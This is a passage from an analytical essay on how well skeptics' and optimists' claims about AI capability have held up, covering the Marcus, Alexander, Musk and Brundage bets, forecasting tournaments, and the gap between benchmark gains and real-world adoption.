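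Marcus's essay on GPT-2 contains no dated forecast. Marcus presented GPT-2 as a test of an old theory, associated with John Locke, that minds get nearly everything from experience and need little innate structure. GPT-2 had almost no built-in knowledge of language or the world and had learned from 8 million websites. Marcus wrote that "so far" the experiment had failed, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. He also rejected OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's claim that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus argued that comprehension is about interpretation, such as keeping track of what has happened to the trophies mentioned in a text, and that this was outside GPT-2's scope.

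If GPT-2's failures were evidence against Locke, successes by a larger model of the same kind should be evidence for him. In 2022 Scott Alexander gave nine of the failed prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3. By his count in Astral Codex Ten, it got five clearly right and two clearly wrong, and the other two depended on how strict the grader was. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed and scored the newer version 4.5 out of 6.

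Alexander marked the answers himself, and generously. Marcus had asked where someone's keys are after they leave them in a pub and go home. GPT-3 first answered that they were in a purse, and Alexander reworded the question twice before it answered correctly. An optimist who rewords a question until the model succeeds makes the same mistake as a skeptic who searches for a prompt that makes it fail. Still, even by the strictest count, GPT-3 answered five questions that GPT-2 could not.

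Marcus accepted part of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes his reply that for any given example "the probability of a correct answer has gone up", but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. In July 2025, in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus asked which of his claims had turned out to be wrong. He wrote that his main claim, from 2022, was that more training data alone would not cure hallucinations or faulty reasoning, and he thought it still held. A reader quoted his 2020 sentence about concepts and suggested that he was moving the goalposts. The reader had given the Springfield sentence to a current model, which concluded that Peter loves Susan and set out the logic in symbols. Marcus replied that he had dealt with this in 2022, and that well-known examples are a poor test of broad abilities because developers can train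 on them.

That reply is easy to check, since anyone can change the town and the names. His 2022 claim that scaling will not be enough is different from the 2020 claim the reader quoted, that a system without concepts will be unreliable. Marcus may have believed both all along, and the 2020 call for different approaches fits the later claim. But success on his examples bears on the 2020 claim, and he did not say whether the newer models now have a clear sense of what concepts mean or have become more reliable without one.

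Marcus's 2022 claim about scaling has become hard to test because developers no longer rely only on more data and larger models. OpenAI trained o1 to reason through problems before answering, and products such as ChatGPT can search the web and run code. If these methods improve reasoning, Marcus can say he was right about scaling, and an optimist who expected AI to reason better by some means would also be right. The claim is therefore little help in predicting what the next system will do unless its makers change only its size.

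The psychologist Steven Pinker, who also argued with Alexander about scaling, doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. He said beforehand that even if it did, this would show neither that human language ability works like a GPT nor that the models were approaching artificial general intelligence. He therefore can't be accused of moving the goalposts, but the later successes also can't count against his view of what GPTs are, only against his doubt that the blunders would go away.

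### Five pictures in three years

Alexander's own bet began with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. It could draw all the things named in a request but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick meant for a fox on an astronaut. It lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander wrote that he expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that DALL-E could not understand meaning in ways that require an internal model of the world. He thought truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence.

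According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they agreed in June 2022 on prompts for five pictures, each in its own style:

1. Stained glass: a woman stands in a library, and the raven on her shoulder has a key in its mouth
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat, which has a top hat on
3. Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama whose tail has a bell on it
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox, and the fox is wearing lipstick
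5. Pixel art: a farmer inside a cathedral holds a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would give the prompts to the best image model, which Alexander would choose, and make ten pictures for each. He would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was "correct in every particular". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

These terms have a date, fixed items, a threshold and a judge, which is more than most commitments have. Alexander nevertheless declared victory early, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, where he counted Google's Imagen as succeeding on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them all with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a small hat.

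Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, had ten of its workers judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split evenly on whether the thing near the llama's tail was a bell, and nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral. Surge also showed workers the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts, which is a simple way to catch people seeing what they hope to see. Nobody guessed a farmer or a cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

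| Pictures from | Model | Prompts passed | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander, in 2025 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

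Surge AI also tested the image generator Midjourney in January 2024, and it did no better than DALL-E 3. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* judged Imagen 3 more generously than Alexander later did, counting four successes and a failure only on the raven prompt. By June 2025, GPT-4o had gotten all five prompts right on the first try, and Gwern's only judgment call was whether the basketball was red.

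Alexander won the bet, but two of his looser forecasts failed. He had expected success within a few months, but nineteen months after the bet, the best pictures Surge could get still fell short. He had also guessed that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger, otherwise basically the same, and able to solve all of these problems. OpenAI did release a DALL-E 3, but by Surge's count it solved two of them. Alexander was right about the outcome but wrong about how soon it would come, and the bet's three-year deadline allowed for that error.

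Vitor conceded the bet but complained that Alexander had slightly changed the terms and had claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander reported the complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologized.

### What the pictures proved

Alexander's account opens by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", but the agreed terms covered only five prompts. Marcus attacked this difference within a day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He granted that Alexander had won and that the field had progressed, but denied that GPT-4o had mastered anything. He asked it for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture,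 the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus also suspected that developers had trained on the five prompts, which had been public for three years.

Training on the prompts probably explains little of the result. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o also correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Alexander replied that it was easy to show success on new prompts of similar difficulty, and a reader had done so with stacked blocks and a horse riding a cowboy.

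Marcus is right that five prompts cannot establish mastery. Alexander had already said much the same in his post, where GPT-4o failed to draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and admitted he couldn't prove the comparison. Both therefore expected harder prompts to fail. Marcus thinks the failures come from limits inherent in language models, whereas Alexander thinks they are a matter of degree.

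A wrong picture is also an ambiguous sign of misunderstanding, because someone may understand a request and be unable to draw it. One reader noticed that ChatGPT tended to draw every watch showing ten past ten. When the reader asked for a watch showing 3:20 in computer code instead, the hands were still wrong, but they weren't at ten past ten, and the accompanying text made clear that they were meant to show 3:20. That suggests a failure of drawing rather than comprehension. But Marcus found that GPT-4o also misread its own pictures when it tried to diagnose the errors, which poor drawing can't explain.

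Vitor had said that the problem needed a real model of the world. After GPT-4o's success, he can either accept that it has something like such a model or give up the assumption that the five prompts required one, which is the choice the physicist Duhem described. Alexander goes too far the other way when he writes that every time people named something AI could never do without real understanding, AI did it through better pattern-matching. He has in mind claims that critics tied to particular examples, which are the easiest to overturn.

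Marcus ended by predicting that clear failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He didn't define "easy", but he reported that it took him less than an hour to find half a dozen failures that a teenager could recognize. Someone could test this by giving a few people an hour each with the best model available on 31 December 2027 and counting how many such failures they find.

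### Offers to Elon Musk

In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He defined AGI as a flexible and general intelligence at least "comparable to" human intelligence in resourcefulness and reliability. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who was not skeptical about AGI, said he was happy with the definition.

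Marcus then predicted five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five.

Other people added to Marcus's stake, and by 3 June the pool had reached half a million dollars. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa, the first to match the stake, joined Marcus in repeating the challenge to Musk. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) accused Musk of misleading the public about how far AI still had to go. The writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet. Musk did not reply, so nobody has taken the other side, but Marcus's five forecasts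 still run until 2029.

In June 2024, two years after publishing the terms, Marcus added the requirement that a single system must do the three tasks. He called this a clarification, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". The requirement makes the bet harder for an optimist to win. It was not a goalpost move, though, because no machine had met the original condition and the word "general" in his definition already supported the requirement. If Musk had accepted the bet, the change would have been serious, because Marcus would have been rewriting an agreement.

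Musk later moved his forecasts earlier. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus took Musk to be claiming that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do, so one counterexample would have refuted him. Marcus listed things he doubted AI would do in time, including driving off-road, babysitting, writing obituaries without making things up, and writing Pulitzer-quality books. Musk again did not reply.

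On 31 August 2026, Musk wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, read this as his old forecast with the date moved from 2025 to 2027, and offered to bet another million dollars. The new forecast is slightly different because it leaves out physical work. Still, a forecaster who sets a new date after each miss without explaining the miss is as hard to refute as a skeptic who sets a new test each time AI passes the last one.

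### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI systems will be able to perform at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage had left OpenAI two months earlier after six years there, most recently as its senior adviser for AGI readiness. He thought rapid progress was most likely, though he wasn't sure it was desirable. If AI systems can perform at least eight of the tasks by the deadline, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

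The stakes reveal more about Brundage than about Marcus. If p is the probability that AI manages eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 20,000 / 22,000, or about 0.91. He should accept only if he is more than 91 percent sure. Marcus should accept if he thinks the chance is anything below 91 percent, so he might put it at 1 percent or at 70 percent. They added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

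Even the 91 percent figure for Brundage applies only if he would have given the money away anyway and cares where it goes. Both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, with the winner choosing the charities. So Brundage will be $20,000 poorer either way, and the bet only decides who directs the combined $22,000. Someone who mainly wanted to make a public point could have accepted with less confidence.

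Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most capable people achieve. Marcus drew the tasks from his earlier lists and left out those that involve physical action, such as cooking, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

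| Task | What the judges would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Whose sense of humour sets the standard |
| Answer questions about a new novel, going beyond the literal text | How many wrong answers "reliably" allows |
| Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious inventions | Which inventions are obvious |
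| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | How many games it may fail to learn |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Who has to find them persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | What counts as a bug if the description was vague |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Almost everything |
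| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Almost everything |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Whether a discovery has shifted a paradigm, perhaps only months after it |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Whether the formal version states the same theorem |

The threshold greatly helps Marcus, since he needs AI to fail only three of the ten tasks. Even if AI does all six of the ordinary and expert tasks, Brundage still needs it to do two of the last four. Of those, AI is most likely to manage the proofs, so Brundage would probably also need it to do at least one of the prize-calibre tasks. A reader commented under the bet that the prize-calibre tasks verged on superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

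Marcus can also win if AI has just one persistent weakness, making things up. The tasks about films, obituaries and legal briefs all prohibit some kind of fabrication. If AI fabricates often enough to fail all three, Brundage loses even if AI can write a great novel, a great screenplay and a Nobel-calibre paper. Marcus's claim about hallucinations therefore matters more to this bet than any claim about understanding, a word that appears in none of the ten tasks.

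Marcus's bet with Brundage set a higher standard than the one he offered Musk in 2022, but the change does not meet the four conditions for a goalpost move, because no machine had met the earlier standard and Brundage accepted the new one. In 2022, three tasks out of five would have shown that AI was general, and all but the cooking task reappear among the ten in the Brundage bet. A system that could follow films, discuss novels and write bug-free code in 2029 would have won the earlier bet for Musk, but it would leave Brundage five tasks short. The prize-calibre tasks come from the list Marcus wrote in 2024 in answer to Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human. They suited that claim, but they go beyond ability "comparable to" a person's, which was all that his 2022 definition required. If a machine does three of the original five tasks in 2029, Marcus should still say that it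 has met that definition, whatever the result on the ten.

### The score so far

Marcus clarified what he expected a few days after making the bet, in a list of predictions for 2025. He had "high confidence" that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of the year, and wrote that he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. The prediction has a date and a number, but not a probability. The reviewer in *2025 in AI predictions* marked it correct, and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four of the ten.

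On 2 September 2026 Marcus, who is a party to the bet, put the number of tasks solved at about zero. The count depends on how strictly one reads the wording. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, published the same month, are good evidence that AI can learn *some* new games quickly and solve original puzzles in them. They do not show that it can learn almost any video game, because commercial games are far larger and many need fast reactions. That task is still unsolved on a strict reading, though it might be considered half done on a lenient one.

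The film task has already produced a similar disagreement. Marcus first proposed a version of it in 2014, calling for a program that could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. In July 2025 he said that of course nobody had solved it. Another commenter pointed out that YouTube now has a button that lets viewers question Google's Gemini about a video, but had no figures on its accuracy. People may not learn for years whether such a feature meets the challenge unless somebody tests it on new films alongside human viewers.

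The code task is less exact than it looks. "Bug-free" is stricter than the standard for human programmers, who test and repair their work for as long as people use it. Suppose a programmer averages one mistake per 10,000 lines, far fewer than most professionals. If the mistakes fall at random, a 10,000-line program will have none only about 37 percent of the time. The task also excludes gluing together code from existing libraries, but nearly all modern software uses libraries, so judges would have to decide how much original code is enough. When a non-expert has described the program, two people can disagree about whether its behaviour is a mistake or what the user asked for.

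The proof task has the clearest wording, mainly because the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the structure of the original. After he discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had first framed it, Marcus and Brundage softened it. The system now has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into formal proofs, using only theorems and definitions that formal libraries already contain or that a limited number of extra pages can supply. Marcus and Brundage have not yet announced the page limit. A proof-checking program can verify each step, so people need only check that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper.

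The test is still demanding because the system must succeed on all 20 papers. A system that converts 95 percent of such papers correctly would pass only about 36 percent of the time, and it would need to convert nearly 97 percent correctly to have an even chance. If it got 19 out of 20, it would fail the test, but Brundage could truthfully say that it can do what Marcus said in 2022 AI would not do.

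The judges, to be chosen by mutual agreement, will have wide discretion. Marcus and Brundage allowed them to consult anyone they like and to decide how general a successful system is. They decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost and do not have to see it performed, so a task does not fail merely because no company saw a reason to try it. That is fair to Brundage, but the judges may have to estimate whether an existing system could have written a prize-calibre screenplay if somebody had spent $1 million on it. They may take months to decide, so the result could come well into 2028.

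## What the pattern means for forecasting AI capability

The judges of the bet between Marcus and Brundage may not decide until 2028. Until then, forecasters may want to rely on how earlier claims turned out. Chess programs, language models and GPT-4o later did things that Hofstadter, the Winograd schemas' designers and Vitor, respectively, had expected to need something much closer to human thought. The next claim that AI cannot do something may fail too.

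### Nine failures out of ten

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this kind of inference. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the probability that it will happen on the next trial at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Suppose someone remembers ten claims that AI could not do some task, and machines have overturned nine of them. The rule gives the next claim a 10/12, or 83 percent, chance of failing. If skeptics made twenty more claims over the same period and machines have overturned none of them yet, there are nine failures in thirty, and the rule gives 10/32, or 31 percent.

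The 83 percent is too high because people remember overturned claims better than those that still stand. Alexander's bet about the pictures led to a series of blog posts, but few people would write about a skeptic who said in 2015 that no AI would plan a wedding and is still right. Someone who remembers all nine overturned claims but only one of the twenty-one that still stand will get 83 percent even with correct arithmetic.

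The 31 percent is wrong for a different reason. It counts the twenty-one standing claims as wins for the skeptics, but a claim that AI will never do something can't be confirmed by any particular date. A machine may overturn it next year, and the share of overturned claims on a fixed list can only rise.

It is better to count how long each claim has been open to refutation. If the thirty claims have been open for an average of five years each and nine have been refuted, that is nine refutations in 150 claim-years, or 6 percent a year. At that rate, a new claim would have a 17 percent chance of being refuted within three years and a 46 percent chance within ten. These numbers are invented, like the others, but they show that the chance of the next claim failing depends on the period the forecast covers.

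The rule also treats each claim as a separate trial, although one advance in AI can overturn many at once. GPT-3 answered five of Marcus's questions that GPT-2 had failed, and it would be odd to count these as five independent failures of skeptics' claims. If three advances overturned all nine failed claims, we could count three failures and one surviving claim, and the rule would give 67 percent instead of 83. The remaining claims are probably connected too. Many may depend on whether AI can work for a long time without a serious mistake, in which case nearly all of them could be overturned in the same year, or none might be.

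Finally, the remaining claims are probably harder to overturn than the earlier ones, since machines tend to do the easier things first. But machines have also improved. Laplace's rule accounts for neither effect, and nobody knows which is larger.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

Since 2021, several groups have asked people for numerical forecasts of AI test scores on specific dates. Because the questions didn't ask whether the systems understood anything, the accuracy of these forecasts shows how well people predict AI when they don't have to judge "understanding".

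Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned some of the first of these forecasts in 2021. The forecasters expected the best score in mid-2022 on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, to be 12.7 percent, but it was 50.3 percent. A year later the results were much closer to the forecasts. Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the 2023 score on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast he had published the summer before, and the score on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, fell at the 66th.

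Steinhardt had thought experts were even worse forecasters than the people he had commissioned, but he based this on what experts told him in hallway conversations. When experts made formal predictions with a small reward for accuracy, they did well. He thinks extra effort may explain some of this, though the experts who volunteer forecasts may also be the better forecasters. Many claims about what AI will never do are more like the hallway conversations than the formal predictions.

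The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on a larger tournament held in 2022. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record on general forecasting questions). The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
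|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. So general caution about technology does not explain why they underestimated AI. However, the same improvements in language models lie behind all four AI results, so the results are not independent surprises.

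Forecasts in a tournament on the site Metaculus showed a similar split between kinds of question. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. When he pooled all the questions, he found no bias in either direction. He also warned that some questions had little to do with AI, such as those about the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run simulations.

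The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. Late that year, the panel's median expert forecast a best score of 14 percent on those problems for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

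That is five years early, but a commenter on the post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. A score of 14 percent is about two problems and 33 percent is five, so the median expert was wrong by three problems. The commenter added that earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one. The forecast was too low, but luck on a few problems could account for a good part of the gap.

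The most successful of these forecasts came from 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened by the end of the year.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
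| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

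The respondents overshot on only one of the five benchmarks, even though half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts were too low by 20 points on Cybench and by nearly 13 on OSWorld. The respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast higher scores than the others, but they were no more accurate overall. The 2022 tournament similarly found no relation between how accurate people were over a few years and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Good short-term forecasts of test scores are therefore weak evidence of who is right about AI in the long run.

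Forecasters who never had to take a position on whether AI understands have often underestimated how well it would do on tests. Skeptics have made the same mistake, and it may be an ordinary failure to anticipate rapid progress rather than a result of their theory of what the systems lack.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend either. Several Cybench forecasters seem to have gone wrong by ignoring the trend and reasoning only that the tasks were very hard. Many skeptics make the same kind of argument when they say a task is too hard for AI.

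### The optimists' record

Optimists have also made many failed forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More than sixty years later, they still can't. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and hire radiologists.

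Musk's dates for AI smarter than any person have also slipped, as the last section described. In 2025 he said that a "digital superintelligence", which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026.

If nine of ten such deadlines have passed without the promised machine, Laplace's rule gives the next one an 83 percent chance of failing too. This doesn't contradict the argument against skeptics, because skeptics and the forecasters who set deadlines make different kinds of claim. One success at any time refutes "AI will never do this task", while one task that AI still cannot do on the chosen date refutes "AI will do everything by 1985". Because both kinds of claim are very easy to refute, we should expect both groups to have bad records even if neither is especially biased.

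The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the dated predictions it checked were too optimistic. One person expected AI to score 75 percent by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the highest score the reviewer reports is 37.2 percent. The reviewer notes a selection effect, since people who make notable near-term predictions tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. One exception was the reviewer's own 2023 guess that language models in 2025 would still fail at some word puzzle close to a given example. The reviewer now admits to having underestimated them.

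*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, has AI automating all coding and then becoming superintelligent, both in 2027. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that speed, something the scenario placed 24 months away would take 37 months.

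The 65 percent is an average of very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Giving every prediction equal weight would have produced a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors averaged over categories instead because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central. That reason is sensible, and the choice made their own forecast look worse.

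The project's leaders moved their expected dates later during 2025. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project has since moved its dates slightly earlier again. These revisions could still be wrong, but readers can see what led to them, which isn't true of Musk's revisions.

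### Passing a test and changing the work

Hinton's remark about radiologists combined a claim about performance with advice about hiring. Even if a program reads every scan better than a radiologist, hospitals might still need radiologists for other parts of the job. Forecasters who know that AI will pass a test therefore still have to predict what will happen when people use it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the difference in software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, were as follows.

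| Output | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at every later stage, and the explanation offered by Demirer and colleagues is that people still have to check the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate how easily AI's output can substitute for this human effort and get an elasticity of 0.25, which is low. To see what such a figure implies, suppose that AI's output *A* and human effort *H* matter equally at some stage and that both start at 1. The standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is then

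output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *H* stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24 when *A* rises to 2.8, and to 1.26 when *A* becomes infinite. Beyond a certain point, better coding models barely increase output unless they also reduce the need for people to check their work.

The number of new apps has also grown, but their total use in the first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the study covered. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps are bad or users haven't found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, where AI may be helping more.

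In a 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued that the public often misreads rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI will soon take everyone's job. He separates four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganization of work, which is the slowest. Factory owners who only replaced their steam engines with electric motors gained little, and it took 40 years to work out how to rearrange factories around electricity. He expects reorganizing work around AI to take decades too.

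AI's practical results don't always lag behind expectations, though. The 421 forecasters who were roughly right about benchmarks expected only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned. A forecaster who routinely assumed disappointing economic effects would have been even further off. Practical use therefore needs a separate forecast, based on data about use.

### Forecasting with the record

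Forecasts of AI capability are more useful when they name a task. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence gave AI an 80 percent chance of doing each of five tasks that year and a 20 percent chance of doing each of five harder ones. The blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked these forecasts in mid-August, with help from two AI models.

| Field | 80 percent task | Status | 20 percent task | Status |
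|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Making games | Write a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Write an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
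| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

The author concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than forecast, but the count doesn't clearly show this. The stated odds imply that AI would do about five of the ten tasks by December. By mid-August it had clearly done two and arguably four, so the total could end up close to five. The author's impression is also based on other evidence, including how early some of the results came.

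The author also admits to choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. This is a serious limitation of forecasting named tasks. An Olympiad problem has a clear right answer, and developers can train a model on thousands of similar ones, whereas planning a wedding involves dozens of people who change their minds. A forecaster who lists only tasks with clear answers will overestimate how fast AI is improving at most work. The list should therefore include some tasks that need human judges, even though they are harder to score.

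Skeptics' claims about reliability need separate forecasts. A system can refute "AI cannot plan a wedding" by planning one successfully, but to refute "AI cannot plan weddings reliably" it has to succeed nearly every time. The failure of many claims of the first kind is therefore only weak evidence about the second. Planning a wedding takes hundreds of steps, so even rare mistakes add up, as they would over the 20 papers in Marcus and Brundage's proof task. Human planners notice and fix many of their mistakes, so a system need not get every step right the first time, but forecasts must then also cover its ability to notice mistakes.

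Suppose a law firm wants to know whether AI will do its routine contract reviews without a lawyer's supervision by the end of 2028. A forecaster might say:

- there is a 90 percent chance that AI will match the firm's junior lawyers on a set of new contracts;
- if it does, there is a 50 percent chance that it will also make no more serious mistakes than they do over a year of ordinary work;
- if it does both, there is a 30 percent chance that the firm will stop checking it.

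The chance of all three is 13.5 percent. The record of failed claims about what AI cannot do bears mainly on the first figure. A skeptic with good evidence about errors could persuade the forecaster to lower the second from 50 to 20 percent, which would reduce the combined chance to 5.4 percent. They could debate reliability this way without arguing about whether AI can review a contract at all. The third figure depends on insurance, law and habit, and neither optimists nor skeptics about AI are necessarily experts on those.

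A forecaster should also ask what result would count against any forecast they are given. If no result would, the forecast should not change anyone's probability estimates. This applies equally to a skeptic who says AI will never *really* write a novel and an optimist who says superintelligence is always a year away. The forecaster should discount only that forecast, not everything else the person says. A skeptic with an untestable view of understanding may still have noticed a real weakness, which the forecaster can turn into a prediction and check.

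Forecasts often include a less obvious way to avoid being proved wrong. Narayanan says that his account of slow change holds until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. That condition is fair, but without a way to tell when a discontinuity has happened, he or a sympathetic reader could cite one whenever AI changed work faster than he expected. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does better. It grades the main predictions of a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027, and rates three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. The "open" and "too early" categories prevent the mistake that produced the 31 percent, which was to count unfinished predictions as successes or failures.
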